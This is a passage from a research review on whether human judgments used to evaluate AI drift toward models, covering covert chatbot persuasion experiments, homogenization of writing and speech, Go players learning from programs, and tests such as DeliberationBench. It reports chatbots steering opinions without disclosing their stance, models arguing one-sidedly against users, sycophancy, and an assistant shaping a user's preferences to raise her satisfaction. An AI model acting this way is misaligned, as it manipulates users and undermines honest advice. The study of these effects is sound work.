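Part of the explanation is that many people never met the argument. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its side by 51 percentage points. This is less than the 60% who saw a mention, because some mentions did not take the assigned side. Dividing the average effect by this increase gives the effect on the people whom the argument reached, on the assumption that the covert instructions could influence opinion only through such conversations:

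0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

If the result were small only because the argument didn't reach some people, this figure would be close to 0.36, but it is about a fifth of that. The argument's failure to reach some people therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold difference, and its weaker effect on those it did reach accounts for the remaining factor of roughly five.

The covert arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They appeared in the middle of a conversation about something else, and people had no reason to respond to them. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the subject averaged 1.9 conversations containing covert arguments, compared with 0.8 for those with the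 fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but a mention of basic income might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation where the subject could naturally come up in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. Over a seven-day window, it was 0.09 SD. The researchers defined these groups afterward, by what people chose to talk about, so the comparison only suggests that the effect faded.

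A side experiment on the same service suggests that covert instructions can change opinions when the subject comes up. Before the main study, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned the service's 4,423 users to one of two versions of the chatbot. If a user mentioned social media, one version argued that it benefits mental health, without disclosing its lean, and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot that week. Opinions in the first group ended 0.168 SD more favorable to social media than in the second, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD. The effect was five times that of the main study, mostly because people were talking about the subject. However, the instructions also allowed much fuller advocacy than those on basic income, which may have been too timid, and the researchers did not register this experiment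 in advance.

The results on conversations and on daily use are compatible, because a conversation about an issue can move opinion considerably, but people seldom have one unless a researcher arranges it. During the study, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%. Velez and colleagues cite similar figures from Anthropic for US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

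### How long a changed opinion lasts

A change in opinion can contribute to drift only if it lasts until people give their labels. When researchers followed up with participants after a month or more, most of the change had faded.

| Study | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: conversations with GPT-4o | 100% | 36% to 42% after one month |
| Velez and colleagues: covert case for social media | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks, 0.06 to 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, 0.03 SD after nine weeks |

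After nine weeks, the effect was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues had also planned to measure how long the effects on opinions about basic income lasted, but they canceled that survey because the initial covert effect was so small.

The effect of a brief exposure therefore seems to fade over weeks or months. Regular conversations could maintain a shift. Suppose that 40% of an effect remains after a month, that the rest fades at the same rate, and that each new conversation adds as much as the first. With one conversation a month, the total shift right after a conversation approaches

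1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the effect of a single conversation. Just before the next one, it is about 0.7 times that effect. A person with this habit would thus always be some distance from where they would otherwise stand, without moving further each year. The assumptions are generous, because someone who has already come close to the model's view has less room to move.

### Which reference data are at risk

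The average shift in a group of raters is roughly the share of people reached, times the effect on each of them, times the fraction of that effect that remains. The findings above give plausible values for a hypothetical comparison, such as an effect of 0.36 SD for a full conversation, with 40% left after a month.

If 2% of a survey panel discussed a policy with a chatbot a month ago, the panel's average shift is 0.02 × 0.36 × 0.4, or about 0.003 SD, which is too small for an evaluator to notice. If every member of a team of graders had such a conversation about the standard they apply, the share rises from 0.02 to 1 and the average shift is 0.36 × 0.4, or about 0.14 SD.

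Drift should therefore occur mainly where people ask models for the same judgments that an evaluator is measuring. A teacher who has a chatbot grade essays every week sees its opinion of each one. A physician who asks one for second opinions learns which findings it treats as serious. Crowdworkers who consult one about the replies they are rating see its judgments of those replies. In these jobs people ask specifically for the model's verdict, so they have a reason to read it closely. Chatbot use poses much less risk to a public survey on abortion or immigration, even if nearly all the respondents use chatbots, because they mostly use them for other things.

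The length and tone of answers are an exception, since people see examples of both in every reply, whatever they asked.

The vote on basic income illustrates how such a shift affects an agreement metric. The open conversation raised the share of people on the side the chatbot argued for by 21 percentage points. Raw agreement between these people and a model that gave the chatbot's answer would rise by the same 21 points. After eight weeks of covert argument, raw agreement would rise by about one point.

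Both figures come from tests of a chatbot that argued against each participant's own view. A real model that gives everyone the same answer has fewer people to persuade, because some already agree with it. If half of a group already agrees with the model and doesn't move, and the other half moves as far as these participants did, agreement rises by about half as much.

### What the field experiment did not test

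Velez and colleagues' result is the best available evidence on covert persuasion in ordinary use, but reference data could drift in ways their design did not include.

The research covered one policy. A commercial model expresses judgments on thousands of subjects, and a person who rarely encounters its judgment on any one subject may still encounter many of its judgments in a year. Each resulting shift in opinion might be tiny, but an agreement score that combines hundreds of items would still reflect their total effect if most of the shifts were toward the model.

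Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, which is evidence against a steady build-up. But people in the covert group averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, so they had little exposure whose effects could build up. The experiment could not show how opinions spread when colleagues, friends and teachers all use the same model.

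For reference data, the most important case these experiments leave out is advice that people ask for. The chatbot inserted its view, unasked, into conversations about something else. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better wants its judgment and may act on it. The open conversation is closer to this situation, but the researchers still chose the subject and the chatbot was trying to persuade.

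The covert chatbot had an assigned position, and it argued against supporters and opponents alike, but models also have views by default. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how those views affect advice. They first made six models choose a side on each of 220 contested questions. In new conversations, they then presented a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's choice, 46% of the replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user's position, the model did not disclose that it had a view.

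This pull was strongest on moral questions and weakest on public policy. The models also differed most visibly on policy, where three largely took the side the user leaned toward, two gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, and Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own side.

Pradhan and colleagues measured what models write and did not test whether anyone changed their mind. They cite earlier work in which ordinary conversations, without any steering, had an effect too small to detect. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, the group without an assigned stance did shift its opinions, so the evidence on default views is mixed. Differences between models also limit how far opinions would drift in one direction. A model that adopts its user's position would leave people more confident in the opinions they already had. Their agreement with that model might be very high because of its sycophancy,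 without the group moving toward a common view.

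## Whether writing and opinions are becoming more alike

People's judgments can change even when their average does not. Suppose half of a group thinks a policy goes too far and half thinks it does not go far enough. If everyone moves toward the middle, the group's average stays the same, but its members agree much more. Researchers call this loss of variety across people homogenization, and it can happen with or without drift toward a model.

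Discussions of AI and homogenization often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Texts that people write with a model's help resemble one another.
- People write or speak more like models even when they are not using one.
- People's opinions are growing more alike.

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reports that studies have found models to be homogenizing "people's language, perspectives, and reasoning". But much of its evidence on language comes from texts that a model polished or generated, which doesn't show how the same people would write without one.

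### Texts written with a model's help

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found the resulting stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers. But the stories were also more similar to one another than stories by people who worked alone.

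Later studies mostly agree, though the effect is small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 SD. If similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then about 59% of the time a random output from the AI group would be more similar to the rest of its group than a random unaided output would be to the rest of its own. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

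Ideas that models produce alone are much less varied than human ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that they were less diverse in all 32 comparisons, with effects from 0.38 to 5.5 SD. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. People who work with a model evidently preserve much of the variety that is missing when the model works alone.

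People's writing seems to become more alike when they hand over more of it to a chatbot. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. A control group of 45 wrote unaided, and the other 55 could use a chatbot however they liked. Of these, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and their essays were about as varied as the control group's. The essays of the 27 heavy users formed a tight cluster. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy and light users may also have differed in other ways.

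The design of the tool also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), questions from a model broadened people's range of ideas. Suggestions from a model narrowed the range in a test of creative uses for objects, but variety stayed high when people invented products. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the reverse pattern across tasks, with more homogenization when people solved a defined problem than in open-ended exercises. The type of task therefore does not yet reliably predict how much variety AI will remove.

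Writing sometimes becomes less varied because one group starts writing more like another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States write on cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both what they wrote and how they wrote it. If an evaluator used the texts they wrote with AI suggestions as a reference for Indian writing, a model that writes in a Western style would probably score too high.

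### Rewriting and the spread of style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, is the largest study of style. It covers more than 880,000 texts and includes an experiment and an analysis of trends.

The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. They had three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrite each text under neutral instructions such as "rephrase". They then scored how complex the writing was before and after. The researchers report that rewriting reduced the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean, by 21% to 50%. This means the standard deviation fell by about 11% to 29%.

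Variance in style fell most when Llama rephrased the Reddit stories. When Llama corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by about a quarter, though not statistically significantly. So rewriting usually makes style less varied, but not with every model and instruction.

Rewriting also shifts style in a particular direction. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and the classifiers more often misclassified younger writers as older and Republicans as Democrats.

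The trend analysis covered Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. The variance of writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It was already falling among the abstracts before the release, and fell nearly three times as fast afterward. The news articles showed a sharp drop at the release.

To connect these declines with AI use, the researchers tested whether the share of texts that a detector identified as AI-written predicted later changes in variance. It did for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news. The test on Reddit stories is fragile because it includes 20 months of earlier values, which means estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 monthly observations. The news test had even less data, so its negative result is weak evidence against a link. Other changes after 2022, such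 as a different mix of writers, could also have contributed to the declines. The experiment is much better evidence that models cause homogenization.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites in 33 months between 2022 and 2025. By mid-2025, their detector identified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In months with more AI text, websites were more similar in meaning but not significantly more similar in style. However, 83% of the US adults surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing.

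Sourati and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with style converging while the meaning of each text stayed much the same. The difference in material may explain this, because a person who asks for a rewrite has already decided what to say, while a model that writes a whole page also chooses much of the content. The two teams also measured style differently. With only 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the observed 0.24 does not rule out a moderate loss of stylistic variety.

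### Why web text cannot show how people write

Words and punctuation that models favor have become more common online. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, analyzed 490,000 English webpages for the Pew Research Center. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, 27 typical AI words, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. The frequency of em dashes roughly doubled.

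These figures mix text that models wrote with text that people wrote. In July 2026, over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. If the share is 35% and all pages are equally long, at least two explanations fit the same total:

| AI words per 10,000 words | Pages by models | Pages by people | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write as before | 52 | 12 | 26 |
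| People also use more AI words | 40 | 18.5 | 26 |

Removing the pages that a detector flags does not solve the problem, because detectors look for patterns that are more common in AI text and so are more likely to flag people who have picked up those patterns. The remaining pages would then show too little change in human writing. If the detector also misses pages that people wrote with some help from a model, those pages raise the estimate of that change. The estimate of over a third is itself uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset of the web, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology.

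In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared its continuations with the original second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the originals. Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency in news rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%.

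The AI-associated words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 71% in German and 26% in English but fell by 30% in Japanese. The collection does not identify the source of each sentence, so a change in the mix of news sites could explain some of these differences. Some of the words were already becoming slowly more common before ChatGPT. Since journalists may use chatbots, the study cannot show that anyone's unaided writing has changed.

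Juzek notes that a rise in AI-style words does not prove that texts have become more alike overall. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, by Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, compared news articles from 2018 and 2024 to see whether their vocabulary had become less diverse. It found more AI-style words, but Juzek describes its evidence of homogenization as unclear. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that only selected words have shifted in scientific papers, with the strongest effect in computer science and almost no effect in mathematics.

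### Unscripted speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of how people use language without help. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology. They compared episodes from before and after 2022, taking equal numbers from each show. The frequency of 20 words that models overuse rose by a weighted average of about 23%. The frequency of synonyms of those words rose by about 3%, which was not statistically significant.

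The results for single words are less consistent. Fourteen became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, including "crucial" and "realm". Speakers used "delve" about 30 times in the earlier episodes and about 50 times in the later ones, too few to rule out chance. Topics may also have changed. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps partly because guests on technology podcasts now talk more about AI alignment. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so the habits of its host and guests affect the later figures more.

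*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found a similar rise in podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. The podcasts totaled about 740,000 hours, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of comparison series that had tracked the word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the actual frequency rose above this estimate in both collections. Some academics read from scripts, which a chatbot may have helped write, so the podcasts are better evidence.

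The team also ran a randomized experiment, which *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) summarizes. People who met a particular word in a conversation with an AI were more likely to use it after the conversation ended. This shows that a model can change people's unaided language, at least briefly. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) says that De Rooij and Biskjaer found a similar sign of carry-over in creative work. After people used AI, their ideas on new tasks also tended to be more alike, but only a few studies tested this.

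People do not seem to imitate chatbots unusually closely. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied conversations in eight languages from WildChat, which Qiu and colleagues had also used to look for feedback between people and models, and found that users adapted their style to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another. Even ordinary adaptation could make people more alike if millions of them talked to a model with one fixed style, because the people they otherwise talk to have many different styles. But Blevins also found that ChatGPT adapts very strongly to its users, so they do not all encounter the same style.

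There is therefore moderately good evidence that people have picked up some words from models. It is less clear how much this matters for human reference data, because someone who says "delve" more often does not necessarily rate an answer higher for containing it. Juzek suggests that repeated exposure may make a model's wording familiar, easier to process and so more acceptable. If so, raters could become more favorable to model prose without noticing, but none of these word counts test that.

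### Whether opinions are converging

Abdulhai and colleagues had a judge model classify each essay about money and happiness as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The increase could be read as evidence that opinions are converging.

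The result does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the questionnaires did not collect participants' own answers to the question before or after writing. People without a firm view may have been more willing to let the chatbot write, in which case their essays would have been neutral because the writers already were. Or the chatbot may have written a balanced essay for someone who still held a strong view. Heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was.

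A second part of the study shows that a model's revisions can change the position a text takes without any change in its author's opinion. The researchers asked three models to revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. The models often changed the argument even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, and a model changed the sentence to mean the reverse. All three models also moved the essays' meaning in a common direction. The students took no part in the revisions, so this shift cannot reflect a change in their opinions.

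Such reversals are possible even though Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting preserves meaning. They measured meaning with a similarity score between the original and the rewritten text, and 87% of scores were above 0.95. Two sentences that use almost the same words about the same subject can score high even when they reach opposite conclusions.

AI-generated text can distort some human reference data even if people's own standards have not changed. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, are not allowed to use AI to generate their reviews, but a detector identified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews, each with one human and one AI-generated review of the same paper. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. Their abstract gives the gap as a full point, which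 does not match these averages. The AI reviews also commented more often on reproducibility and less often on clarity. An evaluator who tested an AI reviewer against all the conference's scores would therefore be counting many AI judgments as human.

Studies that measure opinions directly have mixed results, and few of them examine how much opinions vary. Biased autocomplete moved people's attitudes toward the side it favored, but such a shift can make a group's opinions more or less varied, depending on where its members started. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested could have drawn supporters and opponents of basic income closer together, perhaps with little change in the average opinion, but it barely changed people's opinions. The mixed trends in WildChat concern the topics people raised, not the sides they took.

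The claim that AI is making people's opinions more alike is therefore mainly inferred from texts. It is plausible, especially where people ask similar models for advice on the same question. Testing it would require repeated surveys of people's own views, which these studies do not include.

### How a narrower spread raises agreement

If opinions converge, agreement metrics can rise even when the average view stays the same. Suppose many people rate a chatbot answer from 1 to 5, and a comparable group rates the same answer some years later. The average is 3 both times, but fewer people in the second group give extreme ratings.

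| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 0%, 15%, 70%, 15%, 0% |
| Average rating | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that two random people agree | 26% | 53.5% |
| People who agree with a model that gives a 3 | 40% | 70% |
| People who agree with a model that gives a 4 | 20% | 15% |

The chance that two people agree is the sum of the squared shares. In the second round, this is 0.15² + 0.70² + 0.15² = 0.535.

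The model that gives a 3 gains 30 points, even though it has not changed and the average person has not moved toward it. Comparing this gain with human agreement would not reveal the cause, because human agreement also rose, by 27.5 points. An evaluator might conclude that the raters had become more careful or the instructions clearer.

A narrower spread mainly helps models near the center. The model that gives a 4 loses exact matches, because fewer people now give that rating. But its average distance from people's ratings falls from 1.2 points to 1.0, so it would appear to improve on a metric that gives credit for near misses. Two evaluators using different metrics could therefore disagree about whether this model had come closer to people.

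Cohen's kappa can correct for narrowing if people start giving nearly every answer a 3, whether the answer is good or bad. But if they still rate good answers higher than bad ones and just disagree less about each answer, kappa rises along with raw agreement.

The size of the panel also matters. With three raters, the median panel size in the studies that Mei and colleagues reviewed, an evaluator might use the middle rating as the gold label. Here, that label would be 3 for 57% of possible panels in the first round and 88% in the second, so the model that gives a 3 would again seem to improve. With a very large panel, the middle rating would be 3 in both rounds and the model's score would not change, but an evaluator who recorded only that rating could not tell that people's views had narrowed.

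## Telling learning from drift

Premise 5 is that people's movement toward a model is not simply learning. Where correct answers exist, accuracy shows whether people learned or drifted, as it did when Glickman and Sharot's participants moved toward an accurate algorithm and toward a biased one. The game of Go allows the same check over years of professional practice rather than a laboratory session.

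### Go after superhuman programs

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. From 2017, professionals could train with publicly available programs that played better than any person. They may not use these programs during official games, so their moves in those games are unaided judgments.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared each of the first 30 moves in 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019 with the choice of a single frozen version of the program Leela Zero. Players matched Leela Zero's first choice more often after the first superhuman program became public in February 2017. Before then, the average move left the player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterward, that loss shrank by 0.76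 points, or about 31%.

Copying does not explain all of the improvement. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used another program, KataGo, to rate 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. About 60% of the moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though there is little to memorize at that stage, because about 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence by move 21.

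An earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), used South Korea's military service as a natural experiment. Professional Go players in the military had little access to the programs, and their moves barely improved, but other Korean professionals' moves did improve. The soldiers also had less time to practice, which may explain part of the difference. Even the other players improved very little while they could see only AlphaGo's moves. They made clear progress after October 2017, when they could use Leela Zero to see the winning chances of alternative moves and the likely continuation.

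In all these comparisons, a program grades the players, so someone who adopts the program's mistaken view of a position would get a better grade. Strong programs do make mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that beat KataGo in over 97% of games by tricking it into serious blunders. The result of a game is a better standard because it does not depend on resemblance to any program.

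Results of games between people can show whether players who learned more from the programs gained on those who learned less, but not whether everyone improved, since one player's win is another's loss. Choi and colleagues found that the share of moves exactly matching Leela Zero's rose by about three percentage points more among players under 27 than among older ones. The younger players' winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. Some of this rise may be due to age, because the younger players were also gaining experience. In a regression that controlled for other differences, their gain was 2.4 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the players whose play became more like the program's also became better at Go.

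### What an agreement metric would have made of it

Agreement with human players would have been a poor measure of AlphaGo's skill. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that, in the match against Lee Sedol, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous 37th move. An evaluator scoring AlphaGo on agreement would have counted that move as an error.

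Old games would also have been a poor standard for judging later human play. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied standard corner patterns, the eight-move sequences with which players open a corner of the board. The most common pattern after 2017 had almost never been played before, and its share rose to 18.7%. Standard patterns are meant to give both sides equal chances, and by the programs' estimates the new ones came closer to doing so.

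Players also became more alike. The share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8% to 13% for 15 years, rose to 37%. On a standard index of concentration, variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20. A loss of variety can therefore accompany learning. Shin and colleagues found that games now leave the recorded sequences earlier, which is compatible with this loss of variety because many players can abandon the old patterns for the same new ones.

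People and programs can also grow alike without influencing each other. Researchers replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero that had learned by playing against itself. The later the games, the more often the program chose the same moves as the players. The match rose steeply after 2017, but no program can have caused the earlier increase. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, likewise observes that programs trained without human games arrived at many openings that people already used. People and programs had evidently both found moves that work. Agreement between a language model and people is harder to interpret this way, because the model learned from human writing.

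Resemblance to AI output does not by itself show that human judgment is good. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "strategic tension", which is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Professional games since 2016 have more of it than earlier games and are closer to those of strong programs. But the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and random moves produce even more tension for most of a game.

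### Endorsement and counter-arguments

Most human reference data have no outcome that shows whether a judgment was right, so an evaluator has to look at how the judgment changed and how well it holds up.

One possible test is to tell people how a model influenced them and ask whether they stand by their new judgment. A physician who learned about a dangerous drug interaction from a chatbot would probably stand by it, and would be right to. But people may also stand by a change they should reject. When researchers told participants who had already written their essays that the autocomplete suggestions were biased, the shift in their opinions did not shrink.

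Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a harder case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well. Eventually she eats fast food without guilt and sincerely approves of the assistant's influence. Her earlier self might be horrified. Her later approval cannot justify the influence, because the influence produced that approval.

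A stricter test is to present people with the best case against their new judgment. If a false claim changed someone's mind, a correction should change it back. But the result also depends on who argues the other side. AI systems have moved people's opinions further than elite debaters did, largely by supplying more material, so someone might abandon a sound judgment because the opponent had more to say. Some people are also right without being able to say why. The Go programs rate moves but do not explain them, so a professional who has learned a better move from one may be unable to defend it in words.

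Matters of taste create the opposite problem. A rater who has come to prefer answers with headings may keep that preference through any debate, because it does not rest on a refutable claim. Counter-arguments are therefore most useful for judgments that depend on facts. Both sides should get equal space, and half of the participants should hear them in reverse order so that the same side does not always come last.

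### Two models with opposite views

If people are learning what is true, their answers should move in the same direction whichever model they use. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator randomly divides 200 people into two groups and asks everyone the same yes/no question. Half of each group says "yes". The first group then spends a year with model A, which answers "yes", and the second with model B, which answers "no". Each group moves 20 percentage points toward its model's answer.

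| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First group's agreement with model A | 50% | 70% |
| Second group's agreement with model B | 50% | 70% |
| Correct answers across both groups, if "yes" is right | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers across both groups, if "no" is right | 50% | 50% |

Both developers can report that their model now agrees with its users much more often. But the models contradict each other, so they cannot both be right. One group has become more accurate and the other less accurate by the same amount, so people as a whole are no more accurate than before.

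Average accuracy improves if the correct model is more persuasive. Suppose A's group moves *a* points toward A, and B's group moves *b* points toward B. Average agreement rises by (*a* + *b*) / 2, but if A is right, average accuracy rises by only (*a* − *b*) / 2. With shifts of 30 and 10 points, agreement would rise by 20 points and accuracy by 10. If B is right, agreement would still rise by 20 points, but accuracy would fall by 10. The shift that either model could have produced, which is 10 points in each group here, raises agreement without raising average accuracy.

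Frantzi and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment on feminism. They randomly assigned people to chatbots with opposite stances, and each group's average moved toward its chatbot's side. If the question has a single correct answer, at most one of those averages can have moved closer to it. A difference in taste can't explain such a result, because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start.

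The test can still give a false alarm. One group's model might accurately explain the benefits of a nuclear plant, while the other group's model accurately explains its risks. The groups' judgments would move apart even though both groups had learned something. An evaluator could check for this by having each group use the other model next. If their judgments then converge, each group had probably seen only the benefits or only the risks at first.

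Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test detects only influence that differs between models. Current models often give the same answer where people are divided, and if the models share a mistake, people will move toward it whichever model they use.

### Comparing chatbots with structured deliberation

Another approach is to ask whether people change their minds as they would after careful discussion with one another. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss proposals in small groups and question competing experts, and the organizers survey them again.

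Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and the behavior of AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 US participants online and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. The others talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

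The conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average. Afterward, 44% of these participants said that talking to the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers changed by an average of 0.94 points, in either direction, for the political proposals and 1.30 points for those on chatbots. Not all of this change is due to influence, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, but it was significantly larger than the change in the control group.

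To compare the chatbots with the polls, the researchers calculated the average shift on each proposal. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (*p* = 0.01), and it held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion. The control group showed no such association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), so merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice does not explain the association.

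People's opinions became more alike in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of people's answers had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. After the conversations, it rose by 0.11 points for the political proposals and 0.10 for those on chatbots. This increase was statistically significant, but its difference from the control group was not (*p* = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' sycophancy may be one reason, but they did not test this.

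The six models had similar effects. Only one topic, US emissions targets, showed a significant difference between them, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 topics. Participants did notice differences in quality, rating DeepSeek's model highly and GPT-5 lower than most of the others. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences in influence. The models also tend to share political leanings, so a bias in the same direction could also explain their similar effects.

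### For and against deliberative polls as the standard

The main attraction of a deliberative poll is that it is nonpartisan, and people can accept it as fair without agreeing on what it should conclude. Two people who want opposite tax policies may still agree that balanced information and a discussion with opponents are a good way to form an opinion. Earlier research found that participants also gain knowledge. They change their minds mainly in response to reasons.

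But somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this with complete neutrality. They also note that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. Poll results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A new poll would be more current but less independent of AI, because many participants would now be chatbot users and the organizers might use a model to help draft the briefings.

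A model may also influence people for the better where it departs from a poll, for instance by supplying a relevant fact that the briefings left out. And a model can bring people to the same conclusion as a poll through flattery or false claims. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large differences case by case and advise against training models to match the polls.

Experts' influence on both the polls and the models could also explain the association. Policy experts helped to inform the polls, and the models learned from a great deal of expert writing. If experts lean one way on a question for reasons other than evidence, both could pass on that leaning. DeliberationBench is thus encouraging but limited evidence that some of the movement toward models resembles what informed discussion would produce. It cannot identify which people learned something, and few of the tasks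 on which evaluators score models have a comparable deliberative poll.

### Earlier, present or later self

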